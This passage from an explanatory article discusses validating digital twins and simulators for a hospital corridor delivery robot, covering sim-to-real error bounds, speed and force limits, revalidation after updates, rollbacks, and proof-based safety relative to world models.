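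Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to measure the time from the start of a hazard to the alert, and from the alert to an effective intervention. Suppose the robot takes 0.4 seconds to raise the alert and 0.1 seconds to send the braking command. It travels 50 centimetres in that time and another 18 while stopping. It would hit a visitor who stood 60 centimetres in front of it when the hazard began, even if the monitor worked as designed.

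A monitor of single encounters can also miss slow changes, such as staff cutting in a little more each month. To detect these, the developer can keep running the sequential test on the number of close passes after release. Neither check will detect a self-fulfilling prediction, so the developer would also need to repeat the on-off experiment from time to time.

Some protections shouldn't depend on predictions about people. The motor controller can cap the robot's speed and pushing force, and a bumper switch can cut the power on contact. A 60-kilogram robot carries 30 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second but 2.7 joules at 0.3 metres per second, whatever the simulator predicts the nurse will do. Wang and colleagues note that protecting people may require limiting distance, speed and contact force together. They also warn that a safety layer can repeat the planner's mistake if both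 rely on the same faulty camera or map.

The developer has to set these limits from measurements of the real robot. If the simulated robot stops in 10 centimetres but the real one takes 18, a speed limit based on the simulation would be too high. The limits slow deliveries, but they are the best protection against errors that nobody has found yet.

### Putting a bound on the gap

A developer can also measure how wrong a simulator tends to be, then require the robot's controller to cope with errors of that size. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this with small wheeled robots and a four-legged one. They sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its real movement over one time step with the prediction of a simple model. They repeated this and used the largest difference as their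 bound on the sim-to-real gap.

If only a share ε of all such differences exceed some value, the bound falls below that value only when all N sampled differences do, which has a probability of (1 − ε)ᴺ. With 600 samples and ε at 0.5 per cent, that probability is about 0.05, so the researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the bound covers at least 99.5 per cent of differences.

For the wheeled robots, the bound was 0.198, and a larger set of 2,400 comparisons was consistent with it. The bound combines position in metres with heading in radians, so it isn't a distance. The commands could move these robots no more than 7 millimetres in one step, so most of the 0.198 is probably heading error.

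Akella and colleagues then added random errors up to the size of the bound to every simulated step. They revised their controllers until they could say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of simulated runs would meet their safety test. On hardware, with no further tuning, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 runs and the four-legged robot in all 10. These results are encouraging, but they are compatible with failure rates of up to 7 per cent for the wheeled robots and 26 per cent for the four-legged robot.

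The bound covers only a single step. If each step independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of falling outside it, a run of 200 steps has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that does. The bound also applies only to commands drawn in the same random way, whereas a controller near an obstacle selects particular commands. The tests included fixed obstacles and, for the wheeled robots, three other moving agents, but no people.

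For the corridor, a developer could apply the same arithmetic to whole encounters to avoid adding up errors from step to step. Suppose the largest error in the predicted closest distance is 22 centimetres across 600 randomly chosen encounters. The developer can then be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.5 per cent of similar encounters will have a larger error. A planner that must leave 30 centimetres could accept only paths with a predicted closest distance of at least 52 centimetres. But this rule changes how the robot drives, and perhaps how people respond, so the developer would have to measure the errors again with the rule in force.

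### Widening use and testing again after changes

When the supervised trials go well, the developer can add busy hours, then other wards, and finally remove the minder. Each extension needs its own prediction and count, and the developer should decide beforehand which result would return the robot to the previous stage.

The National Academies call for continual validation of digital twins, which has to account for changes in the real system and in the twin's sensors, its models and the decisions that depend on them. Major changes to the real system may require engineers to rebuild much of the model. Existing methods were developed for more stable simulators, and the National Academies say researchers still have to establish how much of the checking can run automatically while a twin is in use. They also want users to hear about every update and how it changed the validation results.

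This is a problem for a corridor twin that learns from new data every night. Its predictions may improve, but last month's validation describes a program that no longer exists. One compromise would be to let the nightly data adjust a few measured quantities, such as floor friction, within limits that the developer has already tested. Any larger change would count as a new version. The developer could also list in advance which changes require which tests:

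| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New brakes or floor covering | Physics simulator alone, then the joined simulator and a short supervised trial |
| New ward or staff rota | People simulator alone, then the joined simulator and supervised trials |
| New robot policy | Joined simulator, new recorded predictions and supervised trials |
| New simulator version | Everything from step 2 |
| The sequential test rejects a prediction | Pause any extension, find the cause and repeat the steps it affects |
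| Six months without any known change | A short on-off experiment |

For software updates, Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of test cases, then doing a limited release. In one form of limited release, called shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data and computes commands, but the old version still drives the robot. Shadow mode can expose crashes, slow computation and strange commands, but not how people will respond to the new version, because they are still responding to the old one. A developer with several robots could instead install the new version on one of them, though staff who encounter both versions may carry habits from one to the other.

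Developers also need a way to return to an earlier version. Wang and colleagues would count a rollback as successful only if it restores the whole trusted combination of software, passes a set test and finishes by a deadline. This may not be enough for a robot that works among people. If an assertive version has frightened staff, or a timid one has taught them to cut in, reinstalling the old software won't restore their old habits, so the developer also has to recheck the people simulator after a rollback.

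### Proving safety relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose going beyond tests to proofs. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. For the corridor, the specification might be that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving.

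They argue that testing alone isn't enough to assure the safety of dangerous systems, because testers may miss a serious fault. They compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s, before engineers understood the theory well enough to bring the rate below 0.4 per cent. They add that a million safe miles by a self-driving car may be weak evidence of its future safety if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. But the same change in behaviour would also invalidate a world model fitted to the earlier drivers, and any proof that relied on it.

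Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned video simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, a causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics is at level 4. One system can combine levels, with a strict model of the sensors and a weaker one of people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, so they suggest specifying a set of actions each person might take and requiring the proof to hold for every action in the set.

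This would make the corridor robot stop often or travel slowly. Suppose the proof covers a nurse moving in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second. The robot, travelling at 1 metre per second, needs 0.1 seconds to detect her and about 0.28 seconds to stop. In that time it covers 28 centimetres and she could cover 61, so it has to start braking whenever anyone ahead is within about 90 centimetres. In a narrow corridor it would stop for almost everyone. If the robot travelled at 0.3 metres per second, that braking threshold would fall to about 45 centimetres.

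The developer could shorten the distance by assuming, reasonably, that nurses don't lunge towards robots. The proof would then depend on that assumption, which the developer could support only by observing nurses.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that any dangerous AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate models are possible. This may be true of an AI that could threaten humanity, but a delivery robot can knock someone over without an accurate model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a hospital can examine an assumption about walking speed if it is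 written down, but not if it is hidden in a neural network.

They also reply that the proof can include the model's uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a delivery lasts five minutes and the model takes ten steps a second, or 3,000 in all. To keep the chance of a model error during a delivery below 1 in 10,000, ε has to be below about 1 in 30 million. By the rule of three, showing this from data alone takes 90 million steps without an error, or 30,000 deliveries. The developer would need the same number of deliveries to show a collision rate below 1 in 10,000 without any proof.

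*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes narrowing this gap with agents that learn a predictive model and a formally checkable version of it together, and correct both as they operate. The paper presents this as a vision supported by early results. For now, proofs are most useful when evidence from outside the building supports their assumptions. For example, evidence about how fast people can walk comes from many places and won't change when the robot arrives. A finding that 60 per cent of people step aside is a weaker basis for a proof, because it comes from one corridor and may stop being true as soon as the robot changes speed.
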